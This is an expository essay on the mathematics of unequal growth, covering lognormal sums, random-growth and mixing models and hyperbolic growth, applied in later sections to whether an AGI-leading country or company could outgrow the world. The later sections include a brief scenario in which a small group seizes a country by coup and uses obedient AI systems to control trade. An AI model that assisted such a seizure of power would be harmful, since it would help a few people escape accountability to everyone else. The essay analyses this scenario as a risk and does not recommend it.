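The average of a lognormal distribution depends mostly on groups whose growth rates are about st standard deviations above the mean. Slower-growing groups are too small to contribute as much, and faster-growing ones are too rare. Among N groups, the fastest grower is unlikely to be more than about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Once st exceeds this value, the groups that would contribute most are usually missing from the sample. The total then falls short of N times the theoretical average, and a few groups at the top make up most of it.

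Physicists know this threshold from the random energy model, a simplified model of disordered magnetic materials. Each state has a random energy, and its probability is an exponential function of that energy. States correspond to groups, their probabilities to the groups' shares of the total, and cooling to the passage of time. Below a critical temperature, a few states have most of the probability.

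Molchanov and Panov (2018), in *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model*, state the result as a theorem about sums of N lognormal variables. As N tends to infinity, the ratio of the sum to its expected value tends to 1 if the log spread is below √(2 ln N). The ratio tends to one half if the log spread equals √(2 ln N), and the law of large numbers fails above that. Huang and Hanin (2026), in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices*, find the same threshold in sums of products of random matrices. Very many terms contribute to the sum below the threshold, while a small number dominate above it.

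The threshold also applies to growth rates that are not normally distributed. *Operational risk modeled analytically II* (2015) describes a theorem by Ben Arous and colleagues about the sum of exp(tx) over N groups, which is the total under the exponential map. The theorem covers every distribution of rates whose tail falls as exp(−cx^ρ) with ρ above 1, including the normal distribution, where ρ = 2. If t is fixed, the total follows a bell curve when N is large enough, but this can fail if t increases with N.

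Molchanov and Panov find that above half the threshold, fluctuations in the total have a power-law tail instead of following a bell curve. The tail's exponent is √(2 ln N)/(st). For 200 groups with s at 1 percentage point, the tail appears after about 163 years with an exponent of 2, which falls to 1.6 after 200 years. The largest groups in a finite lognormal population therefore resemble those in a Pareto population whose exponent falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does when growth rates are exponentially distributed. The two distributions would be difficult to tell apart in data on a few hundred groups.

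Beyond the threshold, dominance increases gradually. Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, calculates the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index. It is 1 if one group has everything and 1/N if all are equal. For very large N its average tends to 0 below the threshold, and above it to

1 − √(2 ln N)/(st)

This gives an index of one third when the log spread is 1.5 times the threshold and one half when it is twice the threshold. Two groups that each held half of the total would also have an index of one half.

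These results are all for very large N, far more than ten groups. The error bound that Huang and Hanin prove shrinks only as the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of terms grows, so going from ten terms to a billion reduces it by less than half. To calculate a small case directly, suppose that the growth rates of ten groups lie at the average positions of ten random draws from a normal distribution with s at 1 percentage point. The leader's rate is 1.54 points above the mean and the runner-up's is 1 point above it.

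| Years | Log spread (st) | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 32% |
| 200 | 2 | 57% |
| 215 (the threshold) | 2.1 | 60% |
| 300 | 3 | 75% |
| 400 | 4 | 86% |

The leader passes half of the total after about 170 years, before the threshold, and nothing abrupt happens at the threshold. In the same calculation for 200 groups, the threshold comes at 326 years, when the leader has a little under half of the total and the top ten groups together have nearly nine tenths. For the numbers of groups that matter here, √(2 ln N) is a rough guide to when the leader has around half of the total. Actual draws vary widely because the leader's share depends on the difference between the two fastest growth rates.

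Romeo and colleagues study sums with fewer terms than the random energy literature does, and their estimate also suggests that the total departs early from average behaviour. For the total to be close to its expected value, the number of groups must be well above exp((st)²) − 1, which is 1.7 at a log spread of 1 and 54 at a log spread of 2. They derived this for log spreads up to about 1, so the second figure is only approximate, but it agrees with the table, in which ten groups are clearly too few after 200 years.

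Once a few groups dominate, the total also becomes hard to forecast. Kabluchko's *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products* (2009) examines totals of many objects that grow by random factors. Past the threshold where a few objects dominate, no formula based on the number of objects and the elapsed time can predict the total closely, because it depends on how much the largest few happened to grow.

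### What the map assumes

The exponential map leaves out diffusion, although Sandberg's equation in the same post includes it. If one group grows a percentage point faster than another, the map gives a ratio between them of 2.7 after 100 years and 7.4 after 200, and the ratio keeps rising. In the earlier example with ten groups and modest sharing, the ratio settled at about 1.85 for the same advantage. The map therefore exaggerates the long-run spread wherever groups learn from each other, and the error grows with time.

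It also assumes that growth has no limits. With an average growth rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the median group is 55 times as capable after 200 years as at the start, and a group two standard deviations above the mean is nearly 3,000 times as capable. If technology allowed at most a thousandfold increase, no group could be more than about 18 times as capable as the median group at that point. That maximum ratio would shrink further as the median group approached the same ceiling.

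The model so far also assumes that all groups start at the same time and none disappear. Without this assumption, a heavy tail can arise even if all groups grow at the same rate. Newman describes a model by Reed and Hughes in which every group grows exponentially at the same rate and has a constant chance of dying each year. The lifetimes are exponentially distributed, so the sizes at death follow a Pareto distribution whose tail exponent is the death rate divided by the growth rate. If groups grow at 3% a year and 6% die each year, the exponent is 2. Unlike b/t, this exponent does not change over time, so the tail does not become heavier.

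Kim (2023), in *Distribution in the Geometrically Growing System and Its Evolution*, assumes that age and growth rate are both normally distributed across groups. If the two are unrelated, or if older groups grow more slowly, Kim approximates the distribution of sizes by a lognormal. If older groups grow faster, the distribution has a power-law tail. The lognormal approximation fails far enough into the tail, because the product of two independent normal variables has a roughly exponential tail, and the exponential of that product therefore has a power-law tail. Kim's example is the number of Covid-19 infections in each country, where countries with later outbreaks had slower growth. The tail of that distribution became heavier over about two years.

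The map's results depend most of all on the assumption that each group keeps its growth rate for ever, which makes the log spread rise in proportion to time. If every group instead drew a new growth rate each year, independently of its earlier ones, good and bad years would partly cancel and the log spread would be s√t. With s at 1 percentage point, the log spread after a century would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the Gini would be 0.06 instead of 0.52. Dominance by a few groups would also take longer, because the log spread would reach √(2 ln N) only after 2 ln N/s² years, or about 46,000 years for ten groups. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, likewise find that an average over N randomly growing units stays close to its expected value for a time that increases roughly with ln N. The map is therefore a fair simplification only over periods in which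 the same groups keep growing faster than the others.

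## Random growth and the effect of mixing

Under the exponential map, every difference in growth is permanent. At the opposite extreme, no group has a lasting advantage and all differences in growth are due to luck. According to *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019), the French engineer Robert Gibrat found in 1931 that the growth rate of a firm, a city or a family's wealth does not depend on its size. This finding is known as Gibrat's law, or the law of proportional effect. In the simplest model of this law, each group draws a new growth rate every year from the same distribution, regardless of its size and earlier draws.

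### Luck compared with lasting advantages

Suppose that all groups start with the same capability, and let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the yearly growth rates. The logarithm of a group's capability after t years is its starting value plus the sum of t draws. The variances of independent draws add up, so the variance of the logarithm is σ²t and the log spread is

σ√t

The sum of many independent draws also approaches a bell curve, so capability approaches a lognormal distribution. The same reasoning applies to any product of many factors. Sornette and colleagues cite the physicist William Shockley, who used this reasoning in 1957 to explain why some scientists publish up to a hundred times as much as others. If productivity is the product of a person's abilities at ten sub-tasks, somebody who is 50% better than a colleague at each one is about 58 times as productive.

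With σ at 5%, the log spread is 0.5 after a century and the Gini is 0.28. The lasting differences of 1 percentage point in the previous section produced a log spread of 1.0 and a Gini of 0.52 over the same period, although they are only a fifth as large in any single year. Luck produces the larger spread until year 25, when both log spreads are 0.25. After 400 years, the log spread is 1.0 from luck and 4.0 from lasting differences.

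Many real advantages presumably last for some years and then disappear. If each group keeps its growth rate for ten years before drawing a new one, and the standard deviation is again 1 percentage point, the log spread after a century is 0.32, compared with 0.1 for yearly draws and 1.0 for permanent differences.

Under Gibrat's law, a leader's past growth does not predict its future growth, so followers can overtake it by luck. Suppose one group has twice the capability of another, and the standard deviation of each group's annual growth (σ) is 5%. The smaller group has a 1 in 40 chance of being ahead after 25 years and about a 1 in 6 chance after 100. If the groups' growth rates have lasting differences, the ranking eventually stops changing.

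Luck alone still concentrates capability if it operates for long enough. The average of a lognormal distribution exceeds its median by a factor of exp(σ²t/2), so the average outgrows the typical group by σ²/2 a year, or 2 percentage points when σ is 20%. One group has about half of the total when the log spread of N groups is around √(2 ln N). Ten groups reach this threshold after 115 years if σ is 20%, and after about 1,800 years if σ is 5%.

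A lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed in the sense used so far, but Benhabib and Bisin (2018), in *Skewed Wealth Distributions*, call it thin-tailed because they use "thick tailed" only for power laws. By their definition, Gibrat's law alone never produces a thick tail.

### Unequal ages

The logarithm of a group's capability grows by its growth rate multiplied by the time it has been growing. An exponential distribution of growth rates therefore gives a Pareto tail, and so does an exponential distribution of ages. Jones and Kim (2014), in *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality*, use the second route to explain the incomes of top earners. A new entrepreneur starts with an income of y_0, which grows at the rate g. Each year there is a constant chance δ (delta) that a competitor with a better idea displaces the entrepreneur, and the newcomer starts again at y_0. The probability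 that an entrepreneur has lasted longer than x years is exp(−δx). An income above y requires ln(y/y_0)/g years of growth, so

P(Y exceeds y) = exp(−δ·ln(y/y_0)/g) = (y/y_0)^(−δ/g)

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent δ/g, which Newman reports for groups that grow and die. Faster growth at the top makes the tail heavier, and faster displacement makes it thinner. If newcomers' starting income rises with the general economy, g is only the growth above that rate.

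Jones and Kim find that the tail exponent of US wages fell from about 3 in the 1970s to about 1.8 by 2010. If 6% of entrepreneurs lose their position each year, g must rise from 2% to 3.3% in the model to produce this change.

An exponential distribution of ages does not require anybody to die. If the number of groups grows at a constant rate λ (lambda), the groups older than x years are those that already existed x years ago, and their share of the present number is exp(−λx). Reed, in *The Pareto, Zipf and other power laws*, applies this to workers in a growing workforce and to towns that found new towns. He also adds luck, so that each group grows at an average rate g with yearly shocks σ. The tail exponent ζ is then the positive solution of

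½σ²ζ² + (g − ½σ²)ζ − λ = 0

If g is 3% and λ is 6%, the exponent is 2 without luck and 1.5 when σ is 20%. Luck can produce a Pareto tail even without average growth. If g is zero, λ is 6% and σ is 20%, the exponent is 2.3. Reed's model also predicts a power law among the smallest groups. He finds power laws at both ends of the distribution for the earnings of American men and the sizes of American settlements in 1998.

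Plots like Reed's are weak evidence for an exact power law. *Was Pareto right* (Wildauer 2023) lists four studies whose formal tests reject power-law tails in wealth or income data, and notes that much of the literature supporting power laws relies on inaccurate graphical methods.

The explanation based on age also suits companies better than countries, because countries seldom appear or disappear. Kim finds that a lognormal distribution fits countries' populations in 2015 better than a power law does (R² of 0.99 against 0.94). He attributes this to a negative correlation between a country's age and its growth rate. But he estimates each growth rate by assuming that the country began with a single couple, which almost automatically makes older countries appear to grow more slowly.

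Inequality also changes slowly in models of this kind. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) show in *The Dynamics of Inequality* that standard random growth models cannot reproduce how quickly top incomes in the United States pulled away from the rest over the preceding forty years. One of their two remedies is to let some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a time.

Jones and Kim adopt this remedy. In a version without luck, fast growers grow at rate g_H and have a yearly chance p of losing that rate. They produce a tail with exponent (δ + p)/g_H. If δ is 6%, ordinary growth of 3% gives an exponent of 2, but spells of 20% growth that last five years on average give 1.3. The smaller exponent determines the far tail, so temporary advantages can produce a very unequal distribution if they are large enough.

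### The tail exponent with mixing

Mixing can also stop the distribution from spreading forever. Bouchaud and Mézard combine luck with the same pull towards the average as in Sandberg's equation. If there are many groups, their luck cancels out and the average grows steadily. As before, w is a group's capability divided by this average, and mixing changes w by q(1 − w) a year. Luck adds a random yearly shock with a standard deviation of σw.

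The relative distribution settles into a fixed shape with a Pareto tail. To find its exponent, consider a group far above the average. The 1 in q(1 − w) is then negligible, so mixing lowers the logarithm of w by q a year. The logarithm also falls by σ²/2 a year, because the average outgrows a typical group by that much. The total downward drift is

v = q + σ²/2

Random shocks move groups in both directions. Let p(z) be the density of groups at z = ln w. There are more groups just below any high level than just above it, so the shocks carry more groups up past that level than down. The net upward flow is ½σ² times the rate at which the density falls with z, while the drift carries vp groups down. In a fixed distribution the two flows are equal:

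−½σ²·p′(z) = v·p(z)

The density of z therefore falls exponentially at the rate 2v/σ². Since z is the logarithm of w, the distribution of w has a Pareto tail with exponent

ζ = 2v/σ² = 1 + 2q/σ²

Bouchaud and Mézard write this as 1 + J/σ² because their σ² is half the yearly variance. They also show that a wide class of shock distributions other than the bell curve also gives a power-law tail.

The table shows what the solution implies for a very large number of groups when σ is 20%. The last column gives roughly how long a group's lead or deficit takes to fade.

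| Mixing rate (q) | Tail exponent | Median group relative to the average | Share of the top 1% | Time for positions to fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 6 | 0.88 | 4% | 10 years |
| 2% a year | 2 | 0.60 | 14% | 50 years |
| 1% a year | 1.5 | 0.42 | 27% | 90 years |
| 0.2% a year | 1.1 | 0.13 | 69% | 165 years |

Any amount of mixing therefore stops relative inequality from growing forever, but if mixing is weak, inequality becomes very high before it stops growing. The exponent depends on the square of σ, so reducing the role of luck has a large effect. With q at 2%, halving σ from 20% to 10% raises the exponent from 2 to 5.

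Although the distribution is fixed, the groups within it keep changing places. The leaders of one period eventually fall back towards the average and others replace them, which does not happen when growth rates differ permanently.

The formula requires many groups. Among ten groups, none can have more than ten times the average, so a Pareto tail can describe at most a small range of the distribution. The average also fluctuates with the random growth of the largest groups.

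### Mixing with only a few partners

The formula also assumes that every group shares with every other. Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a random network in which each person trades with four others on average. The distribution still had a power-law tail, but with weak mixing its exponent fell below 1, which cannot happen when everybody trades with everybody. When the exponent is below 1, a few individuals hold a substantial fraction of all wealth, however large the population. With σ at 20%, this happens when q is below about 0.6% a year.

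A later study, *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012), uses the less extreme criterion that the variance of relative wealth becomes infinite. When everybody trades with everybody, this happens when the exponent falls to 2, which corresponds to a mixing rate of 2% in the example. On a random network, it happens at higher mixing rates.

The pattern of contacts can matter more than the amount of exchange. If N people stand in a line and trade only with their neighbours, the richest person's wealth relative to the median rises as exp(√N). On a line or a flat grid, a large population ends up in the condensed state, in which a few people dominate, whatever the values of q and σ. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) confirms that wealth does not condense in this way when everyone is connected to everyone else, although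 its distribution is still broad. Technology that spreads only between neighbours or allies may therefore equalise capability much less than the average amount of sharing suggests.

### Zero and negative mixing

If q is zero, the spread of the logarithm of relative capability grows as σ√t without limit. The formula for the tail exponent also shows that no fixed distribution can exist, because at q = 0 it gives an exponent of 1, which would make the average of w infinite, but that average is 1 by definition.

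If q is negative, groups below the average transfer capability to groups above it, and each group's distance from the average grows. With q at −1% and no luck, a group that starts at half the average reaches zero after 69 years. Wealth can fall below zero, as debt, but computing power and output cannot, so a negative q can describe them only for a limited period.

*Far from equilibrium* (Berman, Peters and Adamou, 2016) estimated q for wealth in the United States from 1917 to 2012. They used Bouchaud and Mézard's equation, taking average growth of 2.1% a year from wealth data and σ from the volatility of the Dow Jones stock index, which averaged 16%. For each year, they simulated a million people and searched for the value of q that reproduced the observed wealth share of the richest 10%. They repeated this for smaller top groups, down to the richest 0.01%, and for other measures of inequality.

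The yearly estimates fluctuate strongly, so Berman and colleagues use ten-year averages. These were negative during the stock-market boom of the 1920s and positive during the New Deal, the social programmes of the 1930s. The average for the top 10% peaked at 2% a year and has been negative since the mid-1980s. Even at that peak, the distribution would have needed about 50 years to settle. Berman and colleagues conclude that studies which assume a settled distribution can be badly misleading, because they cannot detect a negative q. The journal version, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis* (2021), reaches the same conclusions.

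The negative estimates surprised the researchers, who had expected a rate of between 2% and 5% a year, as Peters recalls in *Wealth*, an account of the project. When they later included earnings in the model, the estimates became even more negative for the years up to about 2000. Peters adds that the model may be misleading and that they do not claim the economy really works this way. Their q summarises everything that affects the distribution of wealth other than equal growth with random shocks.

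The model gives everybody the same expected growth rate. If rich people earn higher returns year after year, their wealth pulls away from the average, and this appears in the fit as negative mixing. A negative q is therefore not direct evidence that the poor are transferring wealth to the rich. The estimates show that random growth alone would have produced less inequality than actually occurred since the 1980s, but they don't show whether transfers or lasting differences in returns account for the rest.

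*Unraveling the Ergodic Assumption* (Schulte, 2023) applies the same method to France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Its preliminary results also show no tendency towards a fixed distribution of wealth since the 1980s. In earlier periods when there was such a tendency, reaching the fixed distribution would often have taken more than a hundred years. All these estimates concern the wealth of individuals and cannot be applied to countries or companies, which share technology in other ways.

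### Lasting advantages with mixing

Mixing also limits the effect of lasting differences in growth, as in the earlier example with ten groups. Take two groups that grow at 3% and 2% a year on their own, and that mix at the rate q. If r is the ratio of the faster group to the slower one and d is the difference between their growth rates, Bouchaud and Mézard's equation without luck gives

r′ = dr + (q/2)(1 − r²)

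The first term is the effect of faster growth, and the second is the effect of mixing, which becomes stronger as the ratio rises. They cancel when r − 1/r = 2d/q, or

r = d/q + √((d/q)² + 1)

With d and q both at 1%, the ratio settles at 1 + √2, or about 2.4. The following table starts with equal groups.

| Years | Ratio without mixing | Ratio with q at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
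| 200 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 55 | 2.4 |

Mixing makes little difference for the first 50 years, so it would be hard to tell from a few decades of data whether a ratio will settle or grow forever. In the long run, both groups and the absolute gap between them grow at 2.7% a year.

The final ratio depends only on d/q, the difference in growth rates divided by the mixing rate. It is about 1.1 when d/q is 0.1 and about 20 when d/q is 10. Mixing therefore keeps the groups close together only if it is fast compared with the leader's growth advantage.

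When growth is also random, the ratio between the groups fluctuates instead of settling at one value. If both groups have yearly shocks of 5%, the ratio is between 1.5 and 3.5 about two thirds of the time, and the slower-growing group is ahead about 3% of the time.

With more than two groups, let γ (gamma) be the growth rate that all of them eventually share. A group whose own growth rate is g then settles at a relative capability of

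w = q/(q + γ − g)

This formula replaces the exponential map once mixing has had time to take effect. Like the map, it amplifies small differences between the fastest growers, since w rises steeply as g approaches q + γ. But it does not depend on t, so the distribution stops broadening. For the ten groups of the previous section, whose growth rates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the leader's share without mixing was 57% after 200 years and 86% after 400. It settles at 44% with mixing at 1% a year, and at 23% with mixing at 2% a year.

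## Growth that speeds up with size or with a lead

With mixing, a group with a lasting growth advantage still ends up at a finite multiple of the others. This assumes that growth rates do not rise as groups become more capable. If they do, the leading group's advantage widens as it grows, and a fixed amount of mixing may not hold it back. In some models growth speeds up with a group's own size, and in others with its lead over a rival.

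### Hyperbolic growth and a frozen growth rate

Suppose that a group's growth rate is a times its capability, so that

Y′ = aY²

Dividing both sides by Y² gives Y′/Y² = a, and the left side is the rate at which 1/Y falls. The inverse of capability therefore falls by a every year. It starts at 1/Y0, so 1/Y = 1/Y0 − at, or

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − aY0t)

This hyperbola reaches infinity at t = 1/(aY0), which comes sooner for a group that starts with more.

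If the growth rate stayed at its initial value, aY0, Y would instead grow as Y0·exp(aY0t), as in the exponential map. The table compares the two formulas for groups that start at 1 and 1.1, with a = 0.1, so they initially grow at 10% and 11% a year.

| Year | Smaller group | Larger group | Ratio | Ratio with frozen rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
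| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 | 1.20 |
| 9.08 | 10.9 | 917 | 84 | 1.20 |

The larger group's curve reaches infinity after 9.09 years, when the smaller group has only reached 11.

The ratio follows a simple rule. Since 1/Y falls by the same amount each year for both groups, the difference between their inverses is a constant, C. Multiplying 1/Y_2 − 1/Y_1 = C by Y_1 gives

Y_1/Y_2 − 1 = C·Y_1

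The leader's percentage lead therefore grows in proportion to the leader's own capability. In the example, the larger group has grown a hundredfold by year 9, so its lead has also grown a hundredfold, from 10% to 1,000%. This relationship does not depend on the constant a, which affects only how soon the lead widens.

An exponential projection from today's growth rates is a fair approximation until the leader has roughly doubled its capability, because its growth rate has then doubled too. After that, the projection increasingly understates the spread between groups. Remeasuring growth rates every few years would correct this, but the result would no longer be a forecast from today's rates.

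Hyperbolic growth also produces a heavy tail more easily than the exponential map does. The distribution of 1/Y shifts towards zero without changing shape. A group's capability exceeds a high level y when its 1/Y lies between 0 and 1/y. The number of groups in that narrow range is roughly proportional to its width, so the probability of exceeding y falls as 1/y. This is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, and it appears for almost any starting distribution once the leading groups approach the date when their curves become infinite. If growth follows Y′ = gY^φ with φ above 1, the same reasoning gives an exponent of φ − 1.

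### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson applies the hyperbolic equation to national economies in the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He describes the essay as speculative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

His first premise is that AGI, including the automation of physical work, would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Together with the feedback loops that economies already have, this would make growth accelerate instead of staying roughly exponential. The labour loop is not enough by itself, because doubling the number of machines and workers doubles output but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Acceleration also requires technology to improve as the economy grows. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

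He then assumes that a country's growth depends on its own output, so the largest economy grows fastest. Finally, the acceleration has to last until the leader produces more than 99% of world output. He thinks this would require output to double every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks at the limits of technology.

The premise that a country's growth depends on its own output is the easiest to challenge, because countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined output. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

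Davidson thinks this is achievable, and not only for the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output. The United States might pass half by itself if it leads in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. American output is now one third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce 73% of the total, which Davidson gives as about 70%. China could pass half instead if it took the lead.

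A bloc that starts with well over half of total output needs much less growth to reach 99% than one that starts just above half. Under the rule for the ratio, a leader that starts with r times the output of the rest must multiply its own output by 98/(r − 1) to get there, and its growth rate rises by the same factor. The last column assumes that the leader's output initially doubles every 30 years.

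| Bloc's starting share | Growth needed to reach 99% | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2,400-fold | 5 days |
| 60% | 196-fold | 8 weeks |
| 70% | 74-fold | 5 months |
| 75% | 49-fold | 7 months |

A bare majority is enough in the equation, but it would need doubling times shorter than the weeks Davidson finds plausible. A bloc with 70% doesn't need growth nearly that fast.

Another objection to going alone is that no country can produce everything it needs. To make advanced chips without ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, the United States would have to rediscover what the company has learned. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut everybody's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a trade deal that lets it keep pulling ahead.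 If output doubled every year or every week, the loss would be short-lived.

This reply depends on both sides' output falling by a similar factor. Suppose a country has 60 units of output and the rest of the world has 40. If the country loses two thirds and the rest lose half, both have 20, and the country no longer has a majority. The rest of the world contains more suppliers, so the country that leaves might well lose more.

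### Diffusion and precedent

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology diffuses, since followers can copy what a leader has to discover. He gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose makers copied and improved on American training techniques. He also thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce when it announced o1 and published a graph of how its performance rose with computing time.

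He also expects AI companies to spread the technology for profit. AI can supply mental work, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. Competing American companies would therefore earn a lot by telling, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories. Each generation of robots would build the next one locally, so most of the new physical technology would end up abroad. The US government could ban these sales, but a ban would make the country poorer and might send the business to Chinese companies.

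Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He imagines two ways this might happen. A small group might take over the country in a coup and use obedient AI systems to control trade, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He does not know how strong diffusion would be after AGI or how hard it would be to stop.

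A majority may also hold back because outgrowing a minority sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody start. Davidson replies that a bloc might take the risk, that a shared ideology might hold it together, that AI might help its members make binding commitments, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. He finds the ideology and government replies the most convincing. But the government reply applies only to a single country, and the objection from trade makes an alliance a more likely candidate than a single country.

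Even a successful leader might keep its position only for a time, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by seizing resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If every country took a share of space in proportion to its output, the leader's share would stay the same. It would rise only if the first to arrive could take more than its proportion, and Davidson leaves open whether that is likely.

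Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI has $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month to get there in time. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so he thought the company would probably not outgrow the world. He later added that the company would have much better AI than that estimate assumed by the time software had finished improving itself, which makes outgrowing the world more plausible.

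### When copying is slower than invention

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that Davidson overestimated diffusion. Leaks, spying and taking products apart to copy them all happen at a human pace. If AI makes one country progress 100 times as fast as before, human engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to copy a product, which will be obsolete by then. He also expects diffusion to fall once AI systems replace human researchers, because humans would no longer know the important secrets and AI systems would be easier to keep from leaking them.

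Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with extra clues. He also thought that followers learn more from products and publications than from spies. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the followers have comparable AI, while he was describing a period when they do not. Davidson granted that a six-month lead might then be too large for copying to keep up. But if AI software stopped improving while the industrial expansion continued for years, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's and could use it to catch up.

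One can express their disagreement with the mixing rate q. Suppose that two groups grow hyperbolically and also move towards their average at the rate q. When one has a small lead, the lead changes at the rate

aY − q

where aY is the current growth rate. A small lead shrinks as long as growth is slower than mixing and widens once growth is faster. If q stays at 20% a year and growth starts at 3%, a lead of 10% shrinks to about 0.2% by the time growth reaches 20%, and only then begins to widen. On Kokotajlo's view, q stays near its human pace while growth accelerates, so the leader eventually escapes. If q instead rises in step with growth and stays above it, a small lead never widens. Whether the leader escapes therefore depends on how much AI speeds up copying compared with invention, and on who has that AI.

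### The time around the feedback loop

In the hyperbolic equation, new capability contributes to further growth immediately. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens if this feedback takes time, in the case of AI systems that help to build their successors. He calls the time it takes to go once around this feedback loop the "generation time", and he calls growth that reaches infinity at a finite date "singular growth".

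If A_n is capability after n rounds and f(A_n) is the improvement in the next round, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes the same amount of time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite at every date, however steeply f rises. Ord shows that singular growth requires capability to increase without limit as the rounds continue, and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

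In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave the example of AI researchers that double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If the rounds instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time would be infinite, and capability would not become infinite in a finite time even if it rose enormously in each round.

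Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the main training stage of an AI model takes months. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

The groups still diverge when their sizes can't reach infinity in a finite time. If the groups that start at 1 and 1.1 each add 0.1Y² once a year instead of continuously, the larger is 1.43 times the size of the smaller after nine years, rather than 11 times. The ratio reaches 6.8 after 13 years and 41 after 14, and it keeps rising.

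The ratio stops rising in another case. Ord finds it plausible that each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Growth would then accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, become a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off near some ceiling. The ratio between two groups would stay constant during that exponential phase, but it could be large. A follower one year behind has about 91% of the leader's capability when capability grows 10% a year, and 10% when it grows tenfold a year.

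Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of singular growth. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, which is faster than exponential but would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. He also shows that growth under the equation A′ = A·ln A is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, even with instantaneous feedback. Under that equation, the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Sandberg's rule that exponential change makes differences grow exponentially then applies to the gap between two groups' logarithms. This has much stronger consequences than exponential growth in the absolute gap, because it means the ratio between the groups' capabilities grows too.

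### A lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND study of lasting AI leads, Sytsma (2026) directly models the log gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower. A log gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so it is zero when they are equal and about 4.6 when the leader's level is 100 times the follower's. The model has log gaps for the quality of technology (Δx), how widely each bloc deploys AI (Δz), and hardware (Δh). If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the log gap in income is Δx + Δz.

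The leader begins with a head start in all three, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, as long as hardware does not limit deployment, the gaps follow

Δx′ = λ_xΔx + βΔz

Δz′ = ρΔx + λ_zΔz

Here β (beta) measures how much a bloc learns from deploying AI, and ρ (rho) measures how much deployment increases as technology improves. The technology gap shrinks on its own if λ_x is negative, because the follower catches up, and grows on its own if λ_x is positive, as it might when the leader's AI builds better AI. In the simulations, λ_z is always negative, so the deployment gap shrinks on its own.

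A lead grows if λ_x is positive. It can also grow when both gaps decay by themselves, provided that

βρ > λ_xλ_z

Suppose both gaps decay at a rate of 0.2 a year, which by itself would halve them in about three and a half years. For a given technology gap Δx, the deployment gap Δz settles where the amount added each year, ρΔx, equals the amount lost to decay, 0.2Δz, so Δz = ρΔx/0.2. Learning then adds βρΔx/0.2 to the technology gap each year, while decay removes 0.2Δx. The technology gap therefore grows if βρ exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

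If β and ρ are both 0.1, the log gaps shrink at 10% a year, and an income lead of 20% falls to about 2.5% after 20 years. If both are 0.2, the lead stays at 20%. If both are 0.3, the log gaps grow at 10% a year, and the leader has 3.8 times the follower's income after 20 years. The income ratio then grows faster than exponentially, because the amount added to the log gap each year is proportional to the gap. A constant difference in growth rates would add the same amount each year.

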